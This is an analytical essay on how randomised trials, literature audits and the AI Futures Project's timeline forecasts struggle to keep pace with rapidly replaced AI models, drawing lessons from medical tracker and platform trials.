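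Whether newer AI models would help more depends on what was holding people back. On one task the AI often gave wrong information, which a newer model could correct. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. A model that knows more biology may not help much with those skills. The trial can't separate these causes well enough to predict the effect of a 2026 model, but it provides a baseline for measuring that effect if somebody repeats the experiment.

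### Too early, then too late

Medicine had this problem long before AI. In 1987 the health economist Martin Buxton wrote about how difficult it was to evaluate heart transplants. *Adaptation of the By-Band randomized clinical trial to By-Band-Sleeve* (Rogers, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) quotes what people now call Buxton's law: "it is always too early for rigorous evaluation until, unfortunately, it's suddenly too late".

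A trial of a new medical technology seems too early while inventors are still improving it and doctors are still learning to use it. By the time the technology and the doctors' skills are stable, many doctors have made up their minds and will no longer assign patients to treatments at random. Keyhole surgery to remove the gallbladder, for example, spread quickly, and researchers ran trials only after many surgeons were convinced, according to *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis*, a review of surgical trials. *Trials and fast changing technologies* (Lilford, Braunholtz and colleagues, 2000) reports that those trials found no benefit over an operation through a small ordinary cut.

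In the spring of 2025, AI was still slowing down the developers in METR's trial, and an enthusiast could have called the trial premature. By February 2026, METR could no longer get a reliable comparison between work done with AI and work done without it.

Medical devices change faster than most treatments. In *Modeling payback from research into the efficacy of left-ventricular assist devices*, Girling, Freeman and colleagues (2007) describe how better designs improved the outlook for patients with implanted heart pumps, while early assessments of whether the pumps were worth their cost were still based on the first devices.

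Rogers and colleagues had to change their own trial after it began, because surgeons were abandoning a device it was going to study for years. They designed By-Band in 2009 and 2010 to compare two operations for severe obesity, one that fits an adjustable band around the stomach and one that bypasses much of it. Together these made up 80% of such operations in Britain's National Health Service. A third operation, which removes part of the stomach and leaves a narrow sleeve, made up only 8%, and surgeons did not yet agree on how to perform it. By 2013 the band's share of all obesity operations, public and private, had fallen from 33% to 16%, while the sleeve's had risen from 9% to 28%.

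The team had told its funder in advance that it might add the sleeve. The funder agreed in October 2014, and the three-way trial opened in August 2015, after changes to the forms, the ethics approval and the method of assigning patients. In those ten months, a capability that doubles every four months would have grown nearly sixfold.

The change also made the trial much larger. Comparing three operations takes three comparisons instead of one, which raises the chance of a false finding, so Rogers and colleagues lowered the threshold for statistical significance from 5% to 2%. In a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, the lower threshold requires about 24% more patients in each group. Adding a third group brings the total increase to about 86%. The new target was 1,341 patients.

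### Trials that keep admitting new versions

Lilford and colleagues proposed a "tracker trial" to allow for such changes from the start. It begins while the technology is still developing, adds new versions as they arrive, and drops those that do badly. Doctors randomly assign patients to the standard treatment or to a new version that they consider a reasonable alternative. The trial has no fixed size or end date. In the proposal's example, the organisers publish results and revise the rules every three months.

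They used devices for repairing a weakened main artery as their example because the designs were changing almost monthly. Their imagined trial starts in 1999, and three older devices with poor results drop out in 2001. In 2002 the pooled data show a problem with a material that several devices share. By 2003 two devices are clearly ahead of the rest and do better than open surgery, so the trial drops open surgery and compares the two directly.

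A platform trial is a similar design, in which several treatments usually share one comparison group and join or leave under rules written in advance. It is a kind of adaptive trial, which researchers adjust as results come in. Pallmann, Hampson and colleagues (2018) argue that adaptive trials often need less time, less money and fewer participants, but that researchers have been slow to adopt them.

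Each new version of the AI divides a trial's participants into smaller groups. Suppose a trial enrols 600 people a year, gives half of them AI, and records whether each person completes a task that about half of people can do. Suppose also that a new AI model replaces the old one every four months. The table gives the smallest difference in completion rates the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting.

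| Question | People compared | Smallest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI help, averaged over the year? | 300 with, 300 without | 11 points |
| Did one AI model help? | 100 with, 100 without | 20 points |
| Did one AI model help more than the one before? | 100 with and 100 without, for each | 28 points |

The average over the year is the most precise answer, but it mixes results from three AI models, two of them already replaced. The trial is worst at answering the last question, which is the one that people following AI progress usually want answered.

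The fair comparison for each AI model is with people who joined in the same months and worked without AI, because the success rate without AI may change during the year. Suppose it rises from 50% in the first four months to 53% in the next four and 56% in the last four because ordinary websites get better. The average for the year is 53%. In the last four months, people using an AI model that made no difference would succeed 56% of the time, so compared with that average, the model would seem to add three points.

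Lilford and colleagues suggest recovering some precision through "family resemblances": if two devices share a design, a result for one is also some evidence about the other. Results from one minor update of an AI model could similarly inform estimates for another. The method works less well after a big improvement, when the older result may be a poor guide.

Some researchers also accept smaller trials of each version when new versions arrive quickly. *Prioritisation and design of clinical trials* proposes calculating whether adding a new treatment would improve later decisions enough to justify changing the trial. For AI, this calculation would probably favour adding a new generation of models and ignoring most small updates.

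### A tracker trial for AI

Hong and colleagues did part of this. Their rules let the AI group use all the leading models from three companies, so participants got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Adding a newer model took far less work than adding an operation to By-Band, because nobody had to train surgeons or enrol more patients.

But everyone in the AI group got GPT-5 at the same time, about six weeks in, so any improvement afterwards could have come from the new model or from six weeks of practice. Hong and colleagues give a single estimate for all the AI models together. METR's developers could choose their own tools, so they could also switch to newer models during their trial, which has no separate estimate for each model.

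A proper tracker trial would start new groups of novices every few months and randomly assign them to no AI, the previous AI model or the newest one. This could work for laboratory tasks, because beginners have no established way of working with AI to give up. The main obstacle is the laboratory time required. The trial by Hong and colleagues had nearly 24,000 person-hours scheduled, so running it three times a year would take about 72,000. Shorter tasks that more people can finish would reduce both the hours and the number of participants needed.

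Experienced programmers are harder to study because many won't work without AI. Lilford and colleagues expected the standard treatment to become obsolete eventually, after which a tracker trial would compare the newer versions with each other. METR could do the same by assigning developers to use this year's AI for some tasks and last year's for others, an option that is not on its list. Developers who refuse to give up AI might agree to use an older model for half their tasks, although that is a guess. They might still withhold the tasks on which the newer model helps most.

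The results could then be chained together, as benchmarks are in the ECI. If last year's AI cut working time by 20% compared with no AI, and this year's AI cuts it by another 25%, the work now takes 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%, of the original time. Errors would accumulate with each comparison, and the first comparison has to come from a trial in which people still worked without AI. METR has such a trial for early 2025, but the uncertainty from its wide interval would carry over into every later estimate.

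The older AI model also has to remain available. Companies can withdraw models that run on their own computers, so researchers would need an agreement to keep them running, or need to use models they can download and store. Researchers would also have to write most of the rules for admitting new models themselves, since the evaluation of advanced AI has "virtually no established standards of best practice", according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026).

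## Published studies of AI models that had been replaced

In February 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a trial in which nearly 1,300 people each read about a patient's symptoms, then had to name the condition and choose what to do next. Some asked a chatbot, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly Google. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the trial tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. People who used these models named the right condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time, which was no better than the comparison group. GPT-4o was 21 months old when the trial was published.

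Accounts of the study soon began to omit the names of the AI models. The University of Oxford's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), mentions none of them and quotes Rebecca Payne, a doctor on the team, as saying "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician." Reuters (2026) named them but opened its story by claiming that asking AI about symptoms does not help patients make better decisions. Tuoi Tre News made a similar claim in its headline, *AI no better than other methods for patients seeking medical advice* (2026). A month later, The Star reprinted a New York Times article under a headline still in the present tense, *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), although the article explains that users had probably since moved on to different AI models.

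Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* used the trial as an example of research that is already out of date when it is published. It credited Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, with pointing out that the trial covered only those three AI models.

### How far behind the papers are

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor found that GPT-4o was the most common main AI model in papers from late 2025 and early 2026. They searched a public index of research for work since January 2022 that mentioned terms such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM" (large language model), which returned 112,303 papers. They then used an AI model to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept the 18,574 papers that tested a named AI model on a practical task, such as diagnosis or programming, and reported a numerical result.

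In the 12,668 papers for which Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate the gap, the tested AI model was a median of 10.45 ECI points below the best public model on the day of the test. If a paper tested several models, they used the most capable one.

Only 18.4% of the 4,757 papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could use stated the day of the test. For the rest, the two researchers assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the day the AI model came out if that was later. Their result depends heavily on this assumption, and also on how they treat papers that mention only "ChatGPT", without a version.

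| Assumption | Median gap in ECI points | Months of frontier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate (test 180 days before publication) | 10.45 | 8 to 9 |
| Test a year before publication | 3.83 | about 3 |
| Test on the day of publication | 14.84 | 12 to 13 |
| Only the 746 papers with stated dates | 3.52 | about 3 |
| "ChatGPT" means the best AI model it then offered | 2.21 | about 2 |
| No papers that mention only "ChatGPT" | 7.49 | about 6 |

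The last column is each gap divided by 14 to 15 points, the frontier's yearly gain according to Epoch AI. Gringras and Salahshoor give a rate of 12.5 points a year for the period they studied. At that rate, the main gap would be ten months, and the gap in papers with stated dates would be a little over three months.

The 746 papers with stated dates deserve as much weight as all the others, although they may be unrepresentative. About 28% of medical papers state a date but only 5% of programming papers do, and researchers who record the date may also choose their AI models more carefully. But there is a good reason to think that 180 days is too short. It approximates the time from submission to publication, and researchers have to analyse their results and write them up before they can submit anything. If most tests really took place a year before publication, the median gap for all papers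 would be almost the same as for those with stated dates. (Preprints, which appear without peer review, come out sooner, so for them 180 days may be too long.)

The main estimate is probably also too high because it counts every mention of "ChatGPT" without a version as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. Gringras and Salahshoor found 189 papers with such mentions whose full text names the AI model, and in 119 of them the assumption had made the gap too large. Assuming instead that researchers used the best AI model in ChatGPT at the time makes the gap too small, since 46 of the 75 papers with tests after GPT-4o came out had used an older one.

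All these gaps apply to the day of the test, but a reader needs to know the gap on the day of publication. The row for tests on the day of publication approximates that gap at 14.84 points, or about a year of progress. For most papers, this figure doesn't depend on a guess about when the test took place, but it still depends on the assumption about "ChatGPT".

On the main assumptions, the gap grows by 4.07 points a year, or more than three months of progress, so the AI models in papers are improving about two thirds as fast as the frontier. But the growth has not been steady. The median gap was 12.63 points in papers from 2023, 2.21 in 2024 and 14.01 since then. The 2024 gap was probably small because GPT-4, the most common choice that year, was still close to the best available when researchers ran those tests. A researcher who always tests the same AI model can seem up to date for a year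 and then fall far behind after a few releases, so it would be unwise to assume the gap will keep growing by 4 points a year.

### Old AI models, cheap ones and unreported settings

A gap of nine months of progress doesn't mean that the AI model was nine months old. In about one paper in ten, the gap was exactly 12.63 points, the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. That equals ten or eleven months of progress, but the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in the audit came out three months after GPT-4. Those researchers could have closed the gap by using GPT-4, without working any faster.

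Gringras and Salahshoor therefore separate three components: the age of the AI model, its tier (whether the same company already offered a stronger one) and unreported settings. In 4,014 papers, the company had released a stronger AI model within 90 days of the one tested, and the median gap between the two was 12.63 points. That figure isn't robust. In most of these papers, the two models are GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are exactly 90 days apart in the data. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 is one day earlier, and using it puts the pair outside the limit and lowers the median to 8.54. On a different index of AI capability, the median is zero. Testing cheaper AI models clearly accounts for part of the overall gap, but the share can't be determined from the audit.

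Testing a cheaper AI model is sometimes appropriate. For example, a study of the advice patients get from a free chatbot should test that chatbot. The problem arises when researchers or their readers use the results to draw conclusions about the best AI available.

Settings can matter as much as the choice of AI model, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Among papers that tested AI models capable of reasoning at length, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts disclosed whether reasoning was on. Only 5.6% of full texts disclosed whether an AI model that could use tools, such as web search, was allowed to use them. An expert often couldn't work out how far a result was from the frontier, even from the full paper.

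### Claims about "AI" in general

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (interval 47.3% to 57.9%) draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the AI models tested. An AI model labelled the abstracts, and the estimate corrects for its errors using a sample that two people also labelled. The two people sometimes disagreed, and the estimate is 50.2% if one person's labels are taken as correct and 58.6% if the other's are. In the sample, 42% of papers up to 2024 made general claims, compared with 60% of later ones, so the wording has become less specific while AI models and their settings have become more varied.

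Some of these general claims may be reasonable, because the audit treats a conclusion based on a dozen of the best AI models the same as one based on a single old model. In fields where one would expect a human comparison, 8.9% of papers combined the worst features: a gap of at least 12 points, a missing or basic setup, and a general claim with no human comparison. This strict definition probably misses some cases.

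The other study that Axios mentions, on chatbots as therapists, shows how later publications can repeat a claim, which Gringras and Salahshoor did not trace. According to Axios, the researchers tested AI models such as GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku. Brown University's press release, *New study* (2025), announced that AI chatbots systematically violate ethical standards in mental health. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public record of AI incidents and entered the result there in almost the same words, as *AI Chatbots Systematically Violate Mental Health Ethics, Study Finds* (2025). In February 2026, *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cited the research as evidence about "LLM counselors" in general. A month later, the OECD added what appears to be the same study to its record again, as *AI Chatbots in Mental Health Counseling Pose Ethical and Safety Risks*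 (2026). This entry names GPT, Claude and Llama but gives no versions, so a reader could easily assume that it describes the latest ones.

### Slow publication or old choices

Iacono audited 40 studies for *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*. The median age of the newest AI model in each study was 281 days at publication, with a range from 11 to 939. Of the 40 studies, 35 included a model from a family that the company had already replaced, and only three had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor. He picked the studies to cover many subjects and kinds of publication, so these numbers can't be applied to research as a whole. The median is close to the eight or nine months in the larger audit only by coincidence, because that audit measures a gap in capability on the day of the test rather than a model's age at publication.

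Both audits find journals further behind than preprints. Iacono's median lag is 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints, and Gringras and Salahshoor's is 12.63 ECI points for journal articles and 2.91 for preprints. Peer review is probably not the only cause of delay, because three preprints that appeared on 15 July 2026 had tested AI models that were already between 455 and 722 days old.

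Bin Tareaf and colleagues have better evidence that the choice of AI model matters more than delay. They examined 11,628 records in PubMed, a database of medical papers, and found that the average time from an AI model's release to a study's publication grew from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. The median for randomised trials was 21 months. But among studies of AI model families still in development, randomised trials were no further behind than other studies. The overall difference arose because 62% of the trials tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints.

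This comparison includes only 22 trials. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also group "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5, so they could count a trial that used GPT-4o as a test of a discontinued family if its abstract named only "ChatGPT". Some of the apparent preference for old AI models may therefore be due to poor labelling. Even so, if duration were the main cause, one would expect trials of current families to lag too.

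### Distance from the frontier and distance from the truth

An old AI model can still give the right answer to a research question. Gringras and Salahshoor write, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They did not rerun any study to see whether its conclusion would change, but they checked whether papers with negative conclusions about AI had tested weaker models than papers with positive ones. They found no clear difference (0.29 points in the opposite direction, with an interval that includes zero). If old models accounted for most of the pessimism in the literature, one would expect the negative papers to have tested weaker models.

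The Oxford trial's result may be partly out of date. According to The Star, the AI models gave the correct diagnosis 94% of the time when the researchers entered the full description of a case themselves. A more knowledgeable AI model could add at most six points to that. The problem arose in the conversations between users and the models. In about half of the failures, the user had apparently left out something important. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. One participant reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, and GPT-4o suggested rest in a dark room. Another, with the same case, wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room.

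OpenAI replied that its current AI models are much better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. If follow-up questions fixed half of the cases that went wrong because users had left something out, the share of people who named the right condition would rise from 34% to about 50%, which might well be enough to beat Google. If they fixed all of those cases, the share would be 67%, still far below 94%. So the headline finding that AI is no better than a search could be wrong by now, but the finding that people get much less out of a chatbot than it can provide could still be true.

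The best argument for slow, independent research is that the figures on follow-up questions come from OpenAI. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, thinks peer-reviewed studies are necessary because, as she told Axios, "the only checks on AI system development are internal to the firms themselves". If readers dismissed every study of a replaced AI model, a company could answer any criticism by releasing a new model, and the only evidence about current products would come from the companies selling them. A company that says its new model has fixed a fault should have to show this by repeating the original test.

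Checking also finds mistakes. Gringras and Salahshoor had promised to stop and revise their method if two people's agreement on which AI model a paper mainly tested scored below 0.80, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.68. But the check they ran measured whether the two had named any AI model, which gave 0.90, and they carried on. Their September version reports this and recalculates the median gap under other definitions, which give 10.45 to 14.01 points. Iacono produced his audit in two days with the help of GPT-5.6, and he says nobody else coded the studies. His paper was very current, but readers have to trust one person's judgment on all 40 studies.

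### Judging the remedies

Iacono advises keeping old studies and dating their claims. When a journal accepts a paper, its authors would also add a note listing the AI models released since the tests and the conclusions those models might affect. Updates would appear as dated additions, and the original analysis would stay unchanged. Dating a claim takes almost no effort, and it helps even readers who read only the abstract.

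VERSIO-AI, the checklist that Gringras and Salahshoor propose, has 13 items. Three are essential: the exact version of the AI model, the level of capability that the paper claims to describe (for example, the frontier or cheap, widely used products), and whether reasoning was on. Journals would reject a paper without peer review if it left out any of these. Most authors would need about two extra sentences to comply.

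The checklist includes the date of the test but not as one of its three essential items, even though missing dates caused much of the uncertainty in the audit itself. A separate specification of the checklist makes the date essential, and Gringras and Salahshoor have not yet reconciled the two. Adding the date to the essential items would clearly improve the checklist.

It is less clear whether journals would enforce the checklist. An existing guideline for trials, CONSORT-AI, already asks for the version, yet Bin Tareaf and colleagues could identify it in only half of the randomised trials that named an AI model. (Some of the others may give it in their full text, since PubMed records mostly contain titles and abstracts.) Among all medical studies that named a model, the share with an identifiable version rose from 38% in 2023 to 74% in 2026, so reporting is improving anyway. A checklist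 would let readers see how far a study is from the frontier, but it wouldn't bring the study any closer. The Oxford press release also shows how easily the version can be left out when a study is publicised.

Rerunning stored tests on new AI models is the only one of these remedies that shows whether an old conclusion still holds. But retesting a few borderline or safety-critical cases, as Iacono advises, can reveal only large changes. With 50 cases and an AI model that gets about half of them right, the margin of error is around plus or minus 14 points. Researchers could detect a jump like the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, but not a modest improvement. Deliberately difficult cases also give a lower score than the full test would, so researchers have to run both AI models on the same cases. Nobody has tested how well such small reruns predict the result of a full one.

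Rerunning a test takes little work when a computer can score the answers. Researchers could repeat one part of the Oxford trial in an afternoon, but the AI models already scored 94% on that part. To find out whether people now get better advice, the researchers would have to recruit people again, including a new comparison group.

A living review is a summary of research that its authors keep updating as new studies appear. Standard reviews badly need such updating, since in Bin Tareaf and colleagues' data the newest AI model named in a review was typically about ten months older than in ordinary studies. They wrote their own survey as a program that can repeat the search, sorting and analysis, and Gringras and Salahshoor offer a tool that calculates the gap for a single paper. Both make updating much less work. But a review can only collect studies that exist, and 84 of the 11,628 medical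 records were randomised trials, so monthly updates would mostly add more tests without patients or doctors. Living reviews would be more valuable if they also showed which old findings most needed to be retested.

Funders could also pay for access to the best AI models. Gringras and Salahshoor suspect that cost pushes independent researchers towards older and cheaper models, but they did not test this and have no data linking papers to grants. If they are right, money would help with the tier component, but it would do little for a trial whose plan names one AI model and keeps it for two years. For that reason, Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that trials choose the newest model at registration and treat it as replaceable. Funders could also reserve part of the grant to rerun the study when the paper is accepted, which would help even researchers who had started with the best model available.

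## A timeline model revised every few months: AI 2027 and its successors

On 16 August 2026 the forecaster Eli Lifland gave January 2030 as his median date for AI to automate programming at the leading AI company. Twelve weeks later he expected that some time in 2027 AI would be able to take over that company's research as well.

Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group bases its forecasts partly on METR's time horizons and trials with developers, so problems with those measurements also affect the forecasts. But the forecast dates have also moved because the forecasters changed their assumptions, the measure they used and the event they were forecasting.

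### From time horizons to a date

The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI models learn to do AI research and soon far surpass people. The story's dates are based partly on a forecasting model, which the group has since rebuilt.

The forecasters start with the time horizon of the best AI models and how quickly it doubles. Then they choose the time horizon a model would need to automate programming at an AI company. Nobody can measure that horizon yet, because no such model exists. They also estimate how much AI speeds up AI research, since faster research brings every later date forward.

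They choose a range for each of these inputs. A computer draws a value from each range, calculates a date, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of dates, half of which fall before the median. Kokotajlo's August 2026 distribution, for example, had a median of November 2027, with a 10% chance of a date before January 2027 and a 10% chance of one after April 2030.

How much AI speeds up research can matter as much as the time horizons. Suppose automation would take six years if people did the research without AI. If AI makes research twice as fast on average, automation takes three years, but with an average speed-up of only 20%, it takes five.

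Without the speed-up, the time remaining is the number of doublings needed times the doubling time. METR's highest measured 80% time horizon, from early 2026, is about four hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so a time horizon of one year is log₂(2,000/4), or 9.0, doublings away, and one of three years is 10.6 doublings away. The dates below count from April 2026.

| Required 80% time horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
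|---|---|---|
| One working year | 36 months (April 2029) | 49 months (May 2030) |
| Three working years | 42 months (October 2029) | 58 months (February 2031) |

Tripling the required horizon adds six to nine months, because it requires only 1.6 more doublings. The longer doubling time adds more, 13 to 16 months, because it slows every doubling.

Other forecasters reason the same way. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) calculates that if the 80% time horizon doubles every 170 days, it will reach one month in four years. If it doubled every four months, it would get there in just under three years.

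### Four revisions

The events in this table differ from row to row, so the dates are not fully comparable.

| Forecast | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
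| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman coder is somewhat more capable. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so capable that a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

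When *AI 2027* was published, it no longer matched the median forecast of its lead author, Kokotajlo. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Astral Codex Ten reports that his median had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the story came out. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were later. A median can fall after the most likely year when, as here, the distribution has a long tail of late dates. Many readers presumably took the title as the date the authors expected.

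In December 2025, the group replaced its forecasting model. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did. Much of the change came from a different assumption, that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the programming. Lifland's own median moved by only about two years, probably because he had never fully trusted the old model. It gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder when his median was 2030.

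In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the reasons. METR had published its recalculated time horizons, three new AI models had continued the fast trend, and Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He had also cut the required 80% time horizon from three years to one.

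Those last two changes are the opposite corners of the extrapolation table, where they bring the date forward by 22 months. The required horizon accounts for 29% to 39% of that, depending on which change one makes first, and the doubling time for the rest. The new doubling time came largely from data, although the forecasters also mention further analysis of existing results. The new required horizon did not. Kokotajlo lowered it because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and a good impression of one AI model is thin evidence about how long a horizon full automation needs. So perhaps a third of his revision was judgment. (His actual median was earlier than the table's dates because the full forecasting model also allows progress to accelerate.)

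Lifland's median moved about as far, although he shortened his doubling time only to 4.5 months and the update mentions no cut in his required horizon. A shorter doubling time moves distant dates more, and his date was further away. Cutting a six-year wait by 18% brings the date forward by 13 months, which is most of his shift.

METR's recalculation can also move a forecast when no AI model has changed. A forecast that starts from GPT-5 would move about two and a half months earlier just because METR's figure for that model is now higher.

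In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) kept time horizons as one forecasting method and added two others, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at those companies. It explains that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. METR's suite had also run out of long tasks by then.

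They gave coding uplift the most weight. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they extrapolated the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo assumed a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

This yardstick has a clearer end point than time horizons but a much less certain starting point. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the lower of two estimates from METR's second trial, as roughly the minimum for today's uplift. The same calculation gives spring 2030 if it starts from that figure, and September 2027 if it starts from 4, the average in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. The two dates are more than two and a half years apart because METR's trial could no longer measure the effect reliably and employees may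 overestimate it.

The forecasters also used judgment to set the doubling time. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters adjusted this doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it to five, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. For the revenue method, the forecasters assumed that Anthropic's revenue was currently growing five to seven times a year, although it had been growing tenfold, because they expected growth to slow soon.

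Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave nearly the same date and became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, so they were more likely to agree than three separate measurements would be. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have subconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

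Both medians moved forward by about half a year. Since Kokotajlo's three methods agreed, the new yardstick probably contributed little to his shift. From August on, the forecasters also explicitly assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. They had been vague about this before, so anyone who had allowed for government intervention would now give an earlier date without having learned anything about AI.

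The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI models at 1.9 times the earlier pace. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, or about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

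The forecasters also changed the milestone they were forecasting, from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher, so the table understates how far their forecasts moved. In August Kokotajlo had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland's median for it had been about 2030, according to a post Zvi quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. For the same milestone, Lifland's date moved by three years in three months.

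New data caused most of this, and the forecasters name METR's report as the biggest single influence. But the data are uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, its contribution could be anything from 1.24 to 2.6 times, and the low end would have been much less surprising in August.

To turn the estimate into dates, Lifland and colleagues made several simple extrapolations. One projects AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, and gives July or September 2027. Another projects the share of Anthropic's research that AI already carries out and gives late 2027. A third uses employees' reports of how much AI helps them and gives mid-2028.

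They also ran their existing forecasting model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates became later.

Filtering in this way assumes that the forecasting model is sound and that something unlikely happened, but the surprise is also evidence that the forecasting model is wrong. Suppose someone had thought there was a 10% chance that it was badly built, and a 30% chance of a 1.7-times speed-up if it was. After seeing the speed-up, they should raise the 10% to about 45%. Lifland and his colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions, so the simple extrapolations probably deserve at least as much weight as February 2027.

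### Grading the story against events

Kokotajlo also compares events with the story in *AI 2027*, estimates how fast reality is moving relative to it, and rescales the remaining timeline to match. If reality moves at 75% of the story's pace, an automated coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028.

In April 2026 AI Futures Project estimated that AI progress was moving at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on which measures the forecasters included and how they averaged them, and Kokotajlo used 75%. In November they calculated that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. That comparison covers only one of the measures, so it doesn't mean the overall pace had passed 100%.

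The early figure of 65% averaged very different results. Second Thoughts pointed out that the uplift from AI had reached only 17% of what the group had predicted for that date, while revenue had reached 80%. The 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and the construction of data centres. One of the forecasters replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The single average hid the fact that AI was doing well on tests while helping researchers far less than the scenario required.

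The rise from 65% to about 75% reflects both events and changes in scoring. In August the forecasters dropped their old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025, and graded public and internal uplift separately for the first time. They had also lowered their estimate of how much uplift AI provided at the start of the story, which made progress on that measure look slower. To show how much of the rise came from events, they would have to grade the August data by the February rules.

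Some of the failed predictions can't be expressed as a pace. In the scenario, the Chinese government has brought the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but the forecasters saw no sign of this. Their largest numerical error was about public attention to AI. They suspect they chose a poor survey question, because AI seems to them much more prominent than it was a year earlier. They may be right, but the error should still count because they chose the question themselves.

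The assessment of uplift changed most. Within a year it went from 17% of the predicted level to five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on a closely related measure. AI may really have become much more useful to researchers in that time. But such a large change also means that nobody measures uplift well, and the group now gives it the most weight.

### How much the curve decides

The best-known criticism came in 2025 from a physicist who writes as titotal. It challenged the original forecasting model, particularly its assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

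Suppose the first doubling on such a curve takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The doublings then take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on. Infinitely many of them add up to 40 months, so the curve reaches any time horizon, however long, before then. The table shows how long it takes to reach an 80% time horizon of one working year from two starting points.

| Time horizon today | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
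|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 36 months | 24 months |
| 1 minute | 67 months | 33 months |

On the accelerating curve, AI models that can handle only one-minute tasks today would reach the goal just nine months after models that can handle four-hour tasks. The forecast date then depends heavily on the assumed curve and little on METR's measurement.

METR's data can't easily show which curve is right. After a year, the accelerating curve in this example is ahead by only 0.4 doublings, a factor of 1.3, while the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone covers a factor of 13. A good argument for some acceleration is that an AI model that could do every task people can do, however long, would have no finite time horizon. But growth could also slow before that. Redwood Research expects the growth in computing power to start slowing near the end of its four-year extrapolation.

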